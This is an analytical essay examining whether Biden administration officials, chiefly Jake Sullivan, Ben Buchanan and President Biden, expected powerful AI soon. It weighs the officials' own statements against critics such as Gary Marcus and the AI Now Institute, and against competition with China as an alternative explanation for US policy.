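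The first question is whether AI will progress to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged". Their definition of superintelligence includes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps making itself more capable. Bounded AI reaches a limit, at least for a while. Jagged AI might be superb at mathematics and coding but poor at judgement. If superintelligence is possible, even a narrow lead could be decisive and would justify huge investment in frontier models. If AI is bounded and jagged, governments should put more effort into getting people to use it.

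The second is how easily a country can catch up after a rival's breakthrough. If spies can steal the model weights, or a company can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one (distillation), catching up is easy, and the United States should concentrate on spreading its systems abroad before China does. If a frontier model depends on chips, data, skilled people and infrastructure that a rival can't readily reproduce, catching up is hard, and protecting the chips and expertise behind American systems becomes more important.

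The third question is whether China is racing to build the best AI, or is concentrating on using AI and planning to copy American breakthroughs later. Chinese institutions may differ in their behavior, but Sullivan and Feldman think the country as a whole will come close to one pattern or the other.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and reduce the risk of losing control |
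| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a large lead and persuade other countries to trust it |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Strengthen defences, because the technology will spread |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating and get systems into wide use |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safe and widely shared benefits |
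| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

One world can turn into another. Tighter export controls could make catching up harder, and if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would probably start racing immediately.

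Sullivan and Feldman recommend that policymakers choose a base case, the world they consider most likely, and test each policy against it. They also advise hedging by looking for policies that work in several worlds or are easy to reverse, and avoiding any that would do serious damage if the base case proved wrong. In World One, the government might have to consider a second Manhattan Project, with public money, close coordination with companies and military levels of secrecy. In World Seven, secrecy would achieve little, and releasing safe versions of key systems for anyone to use might be better. Computing power, energy, research and skilled people would be useful in most of the worlds. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for each world and intelligence agencies to keep revising the odds of each.

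The framework adds two questions about competition to the spectrum from the 2024 speech. This is an improvement because it gives officials something to do at the extreme end and shows which policies depend on which beliefs. But the framework has no time axis, so superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 belong to the same world, although the first would leave far less time to prepare. The paper also tells policymakers to choose a base case but doesn't name one or give any odds. A government can't spend heavily on all eight plans, so somebody eventually has to decide which worlds are more likely.

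Sullivan avoided that choice again the next month in a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026). When Walter Isaacson introduced World One as perhaps the most likely, Sullivan answered that many people, including the heads of major American AI labs, would say that we live in that world, but he did not say that he agreed. He then called it "totally credible" that catching up would be much easier than many people expected. He also said he could not judge between the experts on whether language models could lead to capable robots or whether that would take a different kind of model, and that the country should bet on both.

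### "The Tech High Ground"

Sullivan (2026) came closest to revealing a base case in his next *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Tech High Ground*, in the May/June 2026 issue. He argued that Americans were wrong to see technological competition with China as a race to a finish line, because it has "no end date". He wrote that the work ahead would take "decades, not years".

Sullivan wanted the United States to secure four lasting advantages, which he called high grounds: industries that can manufacture new technology as well as invent it, armed forces that adapt quickly enough to deter a war, digital systems that other countries want to use, and a relationship with China that stays stable enough for the two countries to cooperate on shared dangers. AI was especially important to this plan, but it was one of several technologies involved, including semiconductors, biotechnology and batteries.

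Sullivan also played down the value of being first, calling it a "short-lived prize". He drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that a country's productivity depends on how widely it adopts inventions as well as on who makes them. In Sullivan's view, the Soviet Union failed to adopt inventions widely and the United States succeeded.

This advice suits the four worlds without superintelligence, especially those where copying is easy. It doesn't suit World One well, because the first country to reach superintelligence might keep its lead permanently, which would be a kind of finish line. If Sullivan had thought World One was the most likely, it would have been odd for him to tell Americans that there was no finish line.

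The essay is about technology as a whole, though, and most of it would make sense however AI developed. Sullivan still warned that competition without regard for risk could lead to a loss of control, and he still wanted AI systems tested before release. The essay is modest evidence that by 2026 he leaned towards expecting slower AI progress, but it doesn't show that he had stopped taking the possibility of faster progress seriously.

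### Why the same policy can follow from different beliefs

A made-up example shows why it is so difficult to work out Sullivan's beliefs from his policies. Suppose that preparing for powerful AI costs 10, in any unit, and that being unprepared when it arrives costs 100. Preparation halves that loss to 50. If *p* is the probability that powerful AI arrives in the period, the expected costs are:

- without preparation, 100*p*
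- with preparation, 10 + 50*p*

Preparation is the cheaper choice when 10 + 50*p* is less than 100*p*, which is true whenever *p* is above 20 per cent.

An official who puts the probability at 25 per cent expects to lose 22.5 with preparation and 25 without it, so she supports the policy. A colleague who puts it at 80 per cent expects to lose 50 with preparation and 80 without it, so he supports it too. A sceptic at 15 per cent would oppose it, because preparation would raise the expected loss from 15 to 17.5. A historian who knew all these costs and saw that both officials had signed the policy could conclude only that each of them thought the chance was above 20 per cent.

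Support for expensive measures with no other purpose is much better evidence of a confident forecast than support for cheap ones. Preparation saves an expected 50*p*, where *p* is the probability an official assigns to powerful AI, so the official at 25 per cent should pay no more than 12.5 for it, while the one at 80 per cent should pay up to 40. At a price of 30, only the second would still be in favour.

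Someone might support even an expensive policy because they think the stakes are high, rather than because they think powerful AI is likely to arrive soon. A person who thought the chance was only 25 per cent, but that being unprepared would cost 320, would also pay up to 40. Sullivan has said a great deal about how much AI matters and very little about how likely powerful AI is to arrive soon, so his support for a costly policy could easily have come from a belief about the stakes. Many real policies also have other benefits. If protecting ordinary military secrets were enough to justify a measure, for instance, an official could support it without thinking about AGI at all.

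### Whether Sullivan's view changed

Sullivan has never given odds, so outsiders cannot tell whether his estimate rose or fell between 2024 and 2026. In October 2024 he attributed the fast timetable to other experts, but by August 2025 he himself was calling it distinctly possible. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been freer to say so once he no longer spoke for a president.

There is better evidence that Sullivan began to think harder about the extreme cases. In August 2025 he told Labenz that he had a hard time understanding ideas such as recursive self-improvement. Five months later, four of the eight worlds depended on a definition of superintelligence that included that idea. Feldman's technical background may explain some of this, but Sullivan put his name to the work and defended it on television.

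In 2026, Sullivan told The Wire China that he and his colleagues were already convinced in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that AI would change almost everything. The remark is weak evidence that he had moved closer to Buchanan's view, because it is about how much AI would matter and includes no date. Sullivan was also looking back more than three years, after events had made that conviction look wise.

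Sullivan was still not giving dates when he spoke at a Harvard forum in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) quotes his estimate that the American lead was about six months and his warning that the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom" on safety. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", but he believed the two countries would need some kind of diplomacy to get through this period. In 2024 he had mostly presented talks with China as a way to understand risks and correct misperceptions, so he now seems to expect more from them.

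On balance, his public position on timing has changed little, while his interest in superintelligence and the dangers of a race has grown. He and Feldman want intelligence agencies to update their odds as new evidence comes in, and it would be useful to know how two more years of evidence have changed his own odds.

### Whether Sullivan contradicts Buchanan

If Buchanan's "quite likely" meant 70 per cent and Sullivan privately thought 30, they disagreed seriously, but their public statements would still be compatible, because something with a 70 per cent chance is a distinct possibility and isn't inevitable.

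They may also have been talking about different kinds of AI. Buchanan's forecast did not depend on AI meeting the full definition of AGI, so the systems he expected could fit the "bounded and jagged" answer to Sullivan and Feldman's first question. His forecast could therefore come true by 2029 even if AI never reaches superintelligence.

They differ in how confident they were willing to sound. Labenz takes short timelines seriously, and he gave Sullivan an easy opportunity to say that he had seen powerful AI coming, which by August 2025 would have made him look far-sighted. Sullivan instead described a split among experts, as he had in October 2024. His account is more credible because it matches what he said in office and is less flattering to him than a bolder claim would have been.

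This account covers only Sullivan's own position. He had a small group of specialists working under him, and some of them may have been much more certain than he was. If people who put the chance of near-term powerful AI at 80 per cent drafted a policy, and a national security adviser who put it at 25 per cent approved it, the text could be the same as if they had all agreed on the odds.

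## The critics' view that the belief was unfounded or unnecessary

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, thinks the belief in near-term AGI was wrong and that American policy depended on it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, thinks talk of AGI mostly helped those companies. A simpler explanation of the policy is that Biden's officials were competing with China and would have done much the same without any view on AGI. This conflicts with Marcus's view that the policy depended on the belief.

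### Marcus's reply to Klein and Buchanan

Marcus responded the day after the interview came out, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI but saw "almost zero chance" of reaching it in the next two to three years. He argued mainly that AI lacked four abilities it would need. It could not reliably apply an abstract rule to examples unlike its training data, reason with abstractions, keep track of individual people and things without inventing facts about them, or understand complex sentences. He wrote that nobody had found a principled solution to any of these problems since he listed them in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*.

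Marcus's clearest example was multiplication. When researchers asked o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, to multiply numbers of different lengths, it failed on long ones, such as a 20-digit number times a 19-digit one. A good calculator gets these right because it applies the same rule whatever the length. Marcus concluded that the model had seen an immense number of examples without learning the rule.

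He then considered three futures: researchers might solve all four problems almost at once, they might solve some within three years and the rest later, or AGI might be impossible. He thought the second was by far the most plausible, because the problems remained unsolved after 25 years of work and half a trillion dollars of spending. AGI needs all four abilities, so it can't arrive until researchers solve the last problem. If they had an even chance of solving each problem within three years, and the four were independent, the chance of solving them all would be one in 16, or about 6 per cent. But the problems probably aren't independent, because one improvement in training could help with several of them.

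Marcus also thought companies were getting smaller gains from making models bigger. He cited GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had meant to be GPT-5 but which received mixed reviews, and Grok 3, which was 15 times the size of its predecessor but generally considered disappointing. Even the kindest reviewers of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes reports, found no signs of originality. He thought the companies had a financial interest in making AGI seem close and had fooled many officials who weren't technical experts.

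GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, after Biden's officials had left, so it is no reason to fault what they believed in 2023 or 2024. The four older problems are better grounds for criticism, since officials could have read about them at any time.

Marcus mainly criticized Klein, who he thought had assumed that AGI was imminent and ignored the evidence against it. He praised Buchanan's call for intellectual humility. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had been humble about what to do rather than about the timing, and Marcus added this to his post. Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better. But Buchanan had separately doubted that any system would fully meet the definition of AGI within four years, so Marcus's estimate of "almost zero" conflicts much more with Klein's summary than with Buchanan's forecast.

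### Which of Marcus's premises still hold

Marcus's premise about originality has held up worst. Fortune (2026) reports that AI has produced a rapid series of results in mathematics since mid-2025, and that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified the result. In hindsight, GPT-4.5 was one disappointing model, not a sign that progress was ending.

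Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean that AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work over several months. He is right that a system that needs expert guidance falls short of AGI, but this is a different objection from the one he made in 2025.

Marcus has a stronger point about whether these abilities extend beyond mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's new system could be a step toward AGI, or could be useful only where a computer can check the answers. Software can check a model's proof, but no comparable check exists for advice on whether to trust a foreign leader. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the checkable tasks include making AI better at making AI. If he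 is right, such a limit should do little to reassure governments.

The premise that AI is unreliable still holds. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute a *Nature* essay's claim that AGI was already here, arguing that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. Marcus also points to a continuing stream of ridiculous mistakes by AI. But the debate has moved a long way since March 2025, when the question was whether AGI could arrive within three years.

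Marcus's theory of how to build AGI is harder to test. In a 2026 stage interview, Antithesis's *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that language models need help from symbolic methods, which use explicit rules as ordinary software does, and that the big AI companies had quietly started to add them. This may well be true, but it doesn't support a long timetable, because companies can use whatever mixture works and a government has to prepare for the finished system. His own deadline isn't until March 2028.

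### The AI Now Institute's case against both administrations

In 2025 the AI Now Institute made a more political criticism, describing AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and absolute that people use it to justify almost any harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's damage to the climate. According to the institute, he thought that people were bad at cooperating on climate change and that AGI had the best chance of solving it.

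On this view, the promise of AGI keeps investors' money flowing and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm existing AI does. The institute says the US government was the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI under both Biden and Trump, because both pushed American companies ahead through investment, executive power and a failure to regulate. It thinks warnings of catastrophe have the same effect, since they make AI sound powerful and encourage an arms race with China and tighter export controls.

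The institute also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme, partly because it feared Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed to meet its own goals. The institute also cites a more recent survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Marcus's doubts about the method, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a researcher who expected a better method within three years could have given the same answer.

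The claim that policy helped the companies is partly right. Buchanan accepts that the administration did little to hold AI back. But its most forceful intervention, the October 2022 chip controls, hurt Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that big companies, "Nvidia chief amongst them", were unhappy with the policies. The institute could answer that the controls helped the companies that build models by handicapping their Chinese rivals. Anthropic did later urge the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. But this argument applies only to model builders, not the whole industry, and it doesn't show that officials acted for the companies' benefit.

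The claim that Biden's team used AGI as an excuse has less support. To show this, the institute would need to identify an official who declined to deal with a present harm because AGI was coming. Schmidt was not in the administration, and the institute cites only the Klein interview and a Trump executive order for its "chief enabler" charge. Sullivan put job losses and misinformation ahead of superintelligence, which also counts against the claim. The institute has a better case on jobs, where the administration did little, but governments neglect workers for many reasons.

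### Competition with China as a sufficient explanation

The China explanation starts from these officials' daily work. Chhabra's job also covered biotechnology and quantum computing, according to the Aspen Security Forum, and he led policy on foreign investment and data security as well as export controls. An official could worry about Chinese investment in a biotechnology company without a forecast of AGI.

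The main policies also had justifications that did not depend on powerful AI arriving soon. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories, was "not an AGI-focused policy at all". Its purpose was to bring back domestic manufacturing of a product the country needed for many reasons. He compared military AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used far better at the start of the Second. A general who expects AI to improve only slowly can still accept that lesson about adopting new technology.

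Export controls on chipmaking also predated 2021. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that the first Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and had restricted exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Biden team then applied much broader controls, but the direction of policy was set before any of these officials reached the White House.

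If competition with China was the real cause, the administration should have treated other strategic technologies similarly, including those unrelated to AGI, and to some extent it did. Jason Matheny, another White House official, asked how many other technologies offered the same kind of opportunity, and Buchanan says they eventually did something similar with biology equipment. Policy should also have stayed consistent between presidents with different views of AI, and it roughly did for chipmaking equipment from Trump's first term to Biden's.

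If Marcus is right that the chip controls rested on AGI being near, their rationale would have collapsed had language models stopped improving. If the controls were instead aimed at China, officials would have kept them anyway, because the chips would still have been useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Progress didn't stop, so nobody has been able to test this. If AI Now is right, policy should have favoured American AI companies even when it did little for security, but the treatment of Nvidia is hard to reconcile with that view.

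Chhabra's testimony also lends some support to the China explanation. He told the senators that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to maintain and extend the American lead. A government convinced that AGI was imminent would presumably have moved faster. But Chhabra was speaking for Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls, so he had a reason to describe the earlier ones as inadequate.

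Rivalry with China explains the team's priorities less well. Buchanan called chips and AI "by far the highest leverage" opportunity the team found, and rivalry alone doesn't explain why they ranked so far above biotechnology or quantum computing. The officials must have had some belief about AI, though it could have been about the importance of computing power rather than the date of AGI. Measures aimed specifically at frontier models, such as limits on exporting model weights, are more likely to provide evidence of a belief in near-term powerful AI, because ordinary trade rivalry offers less reason for them.

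### Where the officials got their information

Marcus's claim that companies fooled the government depends on whom the officials listened to. In 2020 Dario Amodei and several colleagues, who later founded Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws. Buchanan told ChinaTalk it was probably the strongest technical signal of what was coming. The team's technical case therefore relied heavily on work by people who later had a great deal of money at stake. But the paper was public, so outsiders could check it instead of taking a chief executive's word in a private meeting, and GPT-3's performance that year supported it.

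Senior officials depended more on others. AI was a fairly small part of Sullivan's job for most of his four years, according to the introduction to his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. But he says he met sceptics as well as laboratory heads, and he gave the sceptics' view equal weight in his October 2024 speech, which he would not have done if the companies had simply fooled him.

Officials who wanted to know what AI would do in a year's time had to rely partly on the people selling it, even if they also heard from sceptics. Sceptics could criticise the models that companies had released, but only the companies knew how well the next ones were doing.

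### Pay in office and jobs afterwards

Critics have questioned how Buchanan came to work at the White House, although he had no company salary while he was there. Matheny recruited him under a law that lets the government borrow experts from universities. Georgetown University continued to pay his salary and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He and Matheny had both worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Almost all the centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

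Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that staff hired in this way might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, several months before Anthropic's first funding round, that the United States should concentrate on computing power. Moskovitz's money may have helped people with these views reach the government, but Anthropic's interests can't explain why Buchanan held them in 2020.

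Several officials joined or advised AI companies after they left. Chhabra was Anthropic's head of national security when he told the Senate in December 2025 that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". This forecast is firmer than Buchanan's "quite likely", but Chhabra made it on behalf of an AI company, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in office. Buchanan now advises Anthropic and other companies and is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast, but she had worked on economic policy in the White House and was not on the national security team.

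Sullivan joined Harvard on 1 April 2025. The outside activities listed by the Harvard Kennedy School include consulting for the investment firm D.E. Shaw, but no work for an AI laboratory. Kuttner (2026), a columnist at *The American Prospect*, points out that D.E. Shaw's largest holding is in Nvidia and that neither Harvard nor Sullivan's assistant would disclose his fee. He also complains that Sullivan's essay on eight possible worlds reads like an options paper, as if Sullivan were keeping his own options open. The consulting work could plausibly explain some of Sullivan's caution in 2026, but he was equally cautious in October 2024, when he had no such client. Sullivan has also defended the limits on chip exports, which an investor in Nvidia would normally want loosened.

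These jobs are weak evidence that the officials' beliefs were insincere. Someone who expected powerful AI by 2029 would have good reason to work at a company that might build it, so the belief could have led to the job. But the hope of a future job can influence an official, and Kuttner names former Biden regulators, including Lina Khan, who took no corporate work. The jobs are a better reason to discount what the former officials say now than to reject what they wrote in office.

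### Lee's question about what to do

In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee asked what taking AGI seriously would mean in practice, a question that applies to both the officials and their critics. A government convinced that AGI was three years away might nationalise the leading companies, ban the most dangerous research, or help the companies go faster so that China didn't get there first. A sincere believer could support any of these policies, even though they contradict one another.

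The critics are clearer about what to do if AGI is not near. Marcus wants more research into alternatives to language models, and AI Now wants workers to have a real say in how employers use AI. Both proposals would be reasonable even if AGI arrived in 2028, because the research might produce safer systems and workers would have an even greater need for a say. Lee's question therefore also makes it harder to infer belief from policy. The administration's modest programme could mean that few officials expected AGI, or that those who did couldn't agree on what else to do.

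## What President Biden and other senior officials said

Buchanan's forecast would be much more important if President Biden had believed it too. Biden spoke about AI in five prominent speeches between July 2023 and January 2025. In the first three, he said that technology was about to change much faster than before, and in the last two he talked only about AI's importance. He did not say in any of them when AI might be able to do most human mental work.

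### Biden's five speeches

| Speech | What Biden said about timing | Date, pace or stake | Dangers he mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' commitments, July 2023 | More change in 10 years, "or even in the next few years", than in the last 50 | Pace | Threats to democracy, disrupted jobs |
| Signing of the executive order, October 2023 | More change in 10 years, "maybe the next 5", than in the last 50 | Pace and stake | Hacking, fraud, discrimination, chemical, biological and nuclear risks |
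| United Nations, September 2024 | More change in "the next 2 to 10 years" than in the last 50 | Pace and stake | Deepfakes, disinformation, new pathogens, stronger dictators |
| State Department, January 2025 | Nothing | Stake | Losing the American lead |
| Farewell address, January 2025 | Nothing | Stake | Threats to rights, privacy, work and national defence |

Biden gave the July 2023 speech to announce voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. In the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the coming pace of change "an astounding revelation to me". He compared AI with social media, which he thought had shown the harm a powerful technology could do without safeguards. He then asked Congress to limit the collection of personal data and ban advertising aimed at children. These requests had little to do with AI that might soon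 replace office workers.

Biden was more emphatic when he signed the executive order on 30 October. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he says that he can think of no greater change in his lifetime than the one AI might bring, and that AI will accelerate technological change "at warp speed". But most of his examples were already in use, such as weather forecasting, directions for commuters, and software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. He invoked the Defense Production Act to get safety information from AI developers. For workers who might lose their jobs, he had asked for a report on AI and the labour market, which was much less than they would have needed if he had expected AI to take over much of the country's mental work within five years.

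Biden wanted his staff to move quickly on AI. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story, reports that Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace". Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given Biden plenty more to worry about. So Biden had at least considered the possibility that AI could escape human control, although that doesn't mean he expected it soon.

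By the following autumn, Biden was openly uncertain. "Nothing is certain about how AI will evolve," he said on 24 September 2024, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024). He added that no one knew all the answers, and asked how countries should govern AI and whether it would help ordinary people or give dictators more power. He thought there might be no greater test of leadership in the years ahead than AI. Sullivan, his national security adviser, publicly described the same uncertainty to military officers on 24 October.

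On 13 January 2025, Biden asked the next administration to continue his work on AI and clean energy. WAMC's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) calls the choice somewhat surprising, since neither issue was getting attention when he entered public life. According to the transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken* (2025), he said that AI could reshape "entire societies" and that the country must not let it move offshore, as computer chips once did. But he called climate change "the single greatest existential threat to humanity".

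Sullivan told reporters the same afternoon that AI was the most consequential thing happening in the world. The two statements are compatible, because the most consequential development need not be the most dangerous. But Biden would probably not have ranked climate change first if he thought people were likely to lose control of AI within a few years. He could have expected powerful AI and still ranked climate change first, but only if he saw AI mainly as an opportunity or was confident that safeguards would work.

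Biden made his largest claim about AI two days later, in his farewell address, when he called it the "most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time" (Michigan Public, 2025). In October 2023 he had said only "of our time". He warned that AI without safeguards could threaten Americans' rights, privacy and way of life. He was also worried about who controlled the technology, and CBS News reported his warning about a "tech industrial complex", modelled on President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the arms industry. A person could agree with Biden's claim about AI's importance while expecting its main effects to take fifty years, as electricity's did.

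### Why faster change is not a forecast of AGI

In three of the five speeches, Biden predicted more technological change in general over the next ten years than in the last fifty. At the signing, he said AI was accelerating this change, which makes AI one cause of it, along with things like new medicines and better batteries. He did not compare AI with human ability, as any forecast of AGI has to, so the line is not a prediction of AGI, although it sounds like one.

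To change more in the next ten years than it did in the past 50, technology would have to change more than five times as fast as its average rate over those 50 years. To do so in five years, it would have to change more than ten times as fast, and in two years, more than 25 times as fast. If Biden meant the low end of his UN range literally, the claim was extraordinary, but nobody could have checked it, because there is no agreed unit for measuring technological change.

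The line is also older than the argument about AGI. Biden used almost the same sentence in his address to Congress in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, when he was asking for more money for research. In that speech he mentioned AI as one of several fields in which America had to compete. The sentence was therefore part of his case for public investment before Buchanan became special adviser, and he can't have learned it from the events of 2023.

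The low end of the range went from "the next few years" to five years and then to two, while the high end stayed at ten. This is weak evidence that advisers were telling Biden that AI was moving faster than they had thought. "A few years" usually means less than five, so the first change was toward a longer period, and Biden would have had little reason to keep the ten if his advisers had persuaded him that AGI was close.

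Biden's line is almost no evidence of whether he expected AGI by 2027 or thought AI would improve steadily for decades without matching people, since someone with either view could readily have said it and meant it. It is better evidence that he thought the government was too slow for the technology.

### The exchanges with Xi Jinping

Biden's talks with China's leader, Xi Jinping, are a useful check on his speeches, because a government usually talks to its main rival about the risks it takes most seriously. The two leaders first agreed to hold talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the American account, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (The American Presidency Project, 2023), they affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments.

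The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called the agreement to hold talks on AI "a modest deliverable" because neither government had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. It also found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one, since the Chinese statement listed AI alongside subjects such as drug trafficking. Xinhua's brief official report, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), doesn't mention risk.

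The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the summit. Tarun Chhabra led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists American participants from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese participants from bodies including the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator. It does not mention a defence ministry on either side, which suggests that the meeting was not mainly about weapons.

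At the meeting, the Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China. They also talked about AI's benefits for poorer countries and the need to keep lines of communication open. Chinese officials objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Watson said the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety, but gave no timetable and did not mention systems that could do most human work.

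Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also said that their armed forces should develop AI prudently. Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never made the nuclear statement together before. One reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a similarly worded declaration from a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did.

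Another reporter asked how imminent the threat was. Sullivan said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he didn't believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything in these areas. The statement was a first step towards fixing that, but he did not promise further steps.

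Giving a machine control of nuclear weapons would be dangerous even without AGI. In 1983 sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet early-warning system to report incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. The system was crude by modern standards, but it could have helped start a war if it had been connected directly to the launch controls. A leader who thought AI would never match human judgement would have an especially good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

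The exchanges are therefore good evidence that Biden's team took accidents and misuse seriously, but weak evidence that it expected powerful AI soon. The public accounts of all three meetings don't mention how to detect a dangerous training run or what to do if one country lost control of a system, which two governments that both expected superintelligence might have discussed. However, a joint statement includes only what both sides will accept, and China was suspicious of American motives. Chhabra could also have raised such dangers in Geneva without Watson mentioning it.

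The pace of the talks is also hard to interpret. The two governments announced one formal meeting on AI in the year between the summits, followed by a single commitment on nuclear weapons. This seems slow for officials who thought powerful AI might be two or three years away, but China had as much control over the pace as they did. When reporters in Lima asked whether Donald Trump would honour the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

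### What Biden's colleagues said about timing

Vice President Kamala Harris was the most senior official after Biden to speak regularly about AI. When she introduced him at the signing of the executive order, she talked about algorithmic discrimination, breaches of privacy and deepfakes, and said AI developed in one country could affect billions of people elsewhere. She did not indicate when more capable systems might arrive.

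Two days later, in a speech in London, Harris argued that people should not reserve the word "existential" for future catastrophes. She said that an elderly man who lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm might also feel that his existence was threatened. She accepted that AI could cause much larger disasters, so this was a disagreement about priorities, though a real one. Harris used a rare international speech partly to bring attention back to harm that had already happened, while an official confident that AGI was three years away would probably have used it to discuss preparing for AGI.

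In November 2024, Gina Raimondo told an international meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco that it would be unwise to advance AI as quickly as possible without thinking about the consequences. Like Biden's later speeches, her remarks were about the stakes of AI. A month later, she told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that the United States had to innovate faster instead.

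That remark is some evidence that not all of the leadership shared Buchanan's expectations. If powerful AI were likely by 2028, the chip controls that Raimondo's department enforced would be extremely valuable, because delaying China by even two years could decide which country got it first. Her comment fits better with the expectation that the competition would last for decades, in which case a two-year delay would matter less and American innovation would matter more. However, she may simply have doubted that the controls could delay China by much.

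Chhabra is the only one of these colleagues who has made a clear forecast on the record, in his Senate testimony for Anthropic in December 2025. The White House trusted him with its most sensitive talks on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, but that doesn't prove he already held this view then.

Saif Khan, Anne Neuberger, Bruce Reed and Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, do not appear to have publicly given a date for AGI while in office. Reed's story about the film describes the president's worries, and Reed didn't claim that he or Biden expected a rogue AI soon. Khan belonged to the small group that Buchanan credits with an early belief in computing power. He is therefore more likely than Reed or Neuberger to have believed in near-term powerful AI, but whether he did is still a guess.

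Their public silence is only weak evidence that they did not expect AGI soon, since Buchanan himself is not known to have made his forecast in public until after he left. It is not evidence that they did expect it, and anyone who claims that many White House officials held this belief has to rely mostly on private conversations.

### How far up the belief went

There is no good evidence that Biden forecast powerful AI within a few years. He thought that AI was enormously important and that the government had to move faster, and he stressed both points at the end of his presidency. His clearest statement about AI's future was that nobody knew how it would develop. He may have said something different in private.

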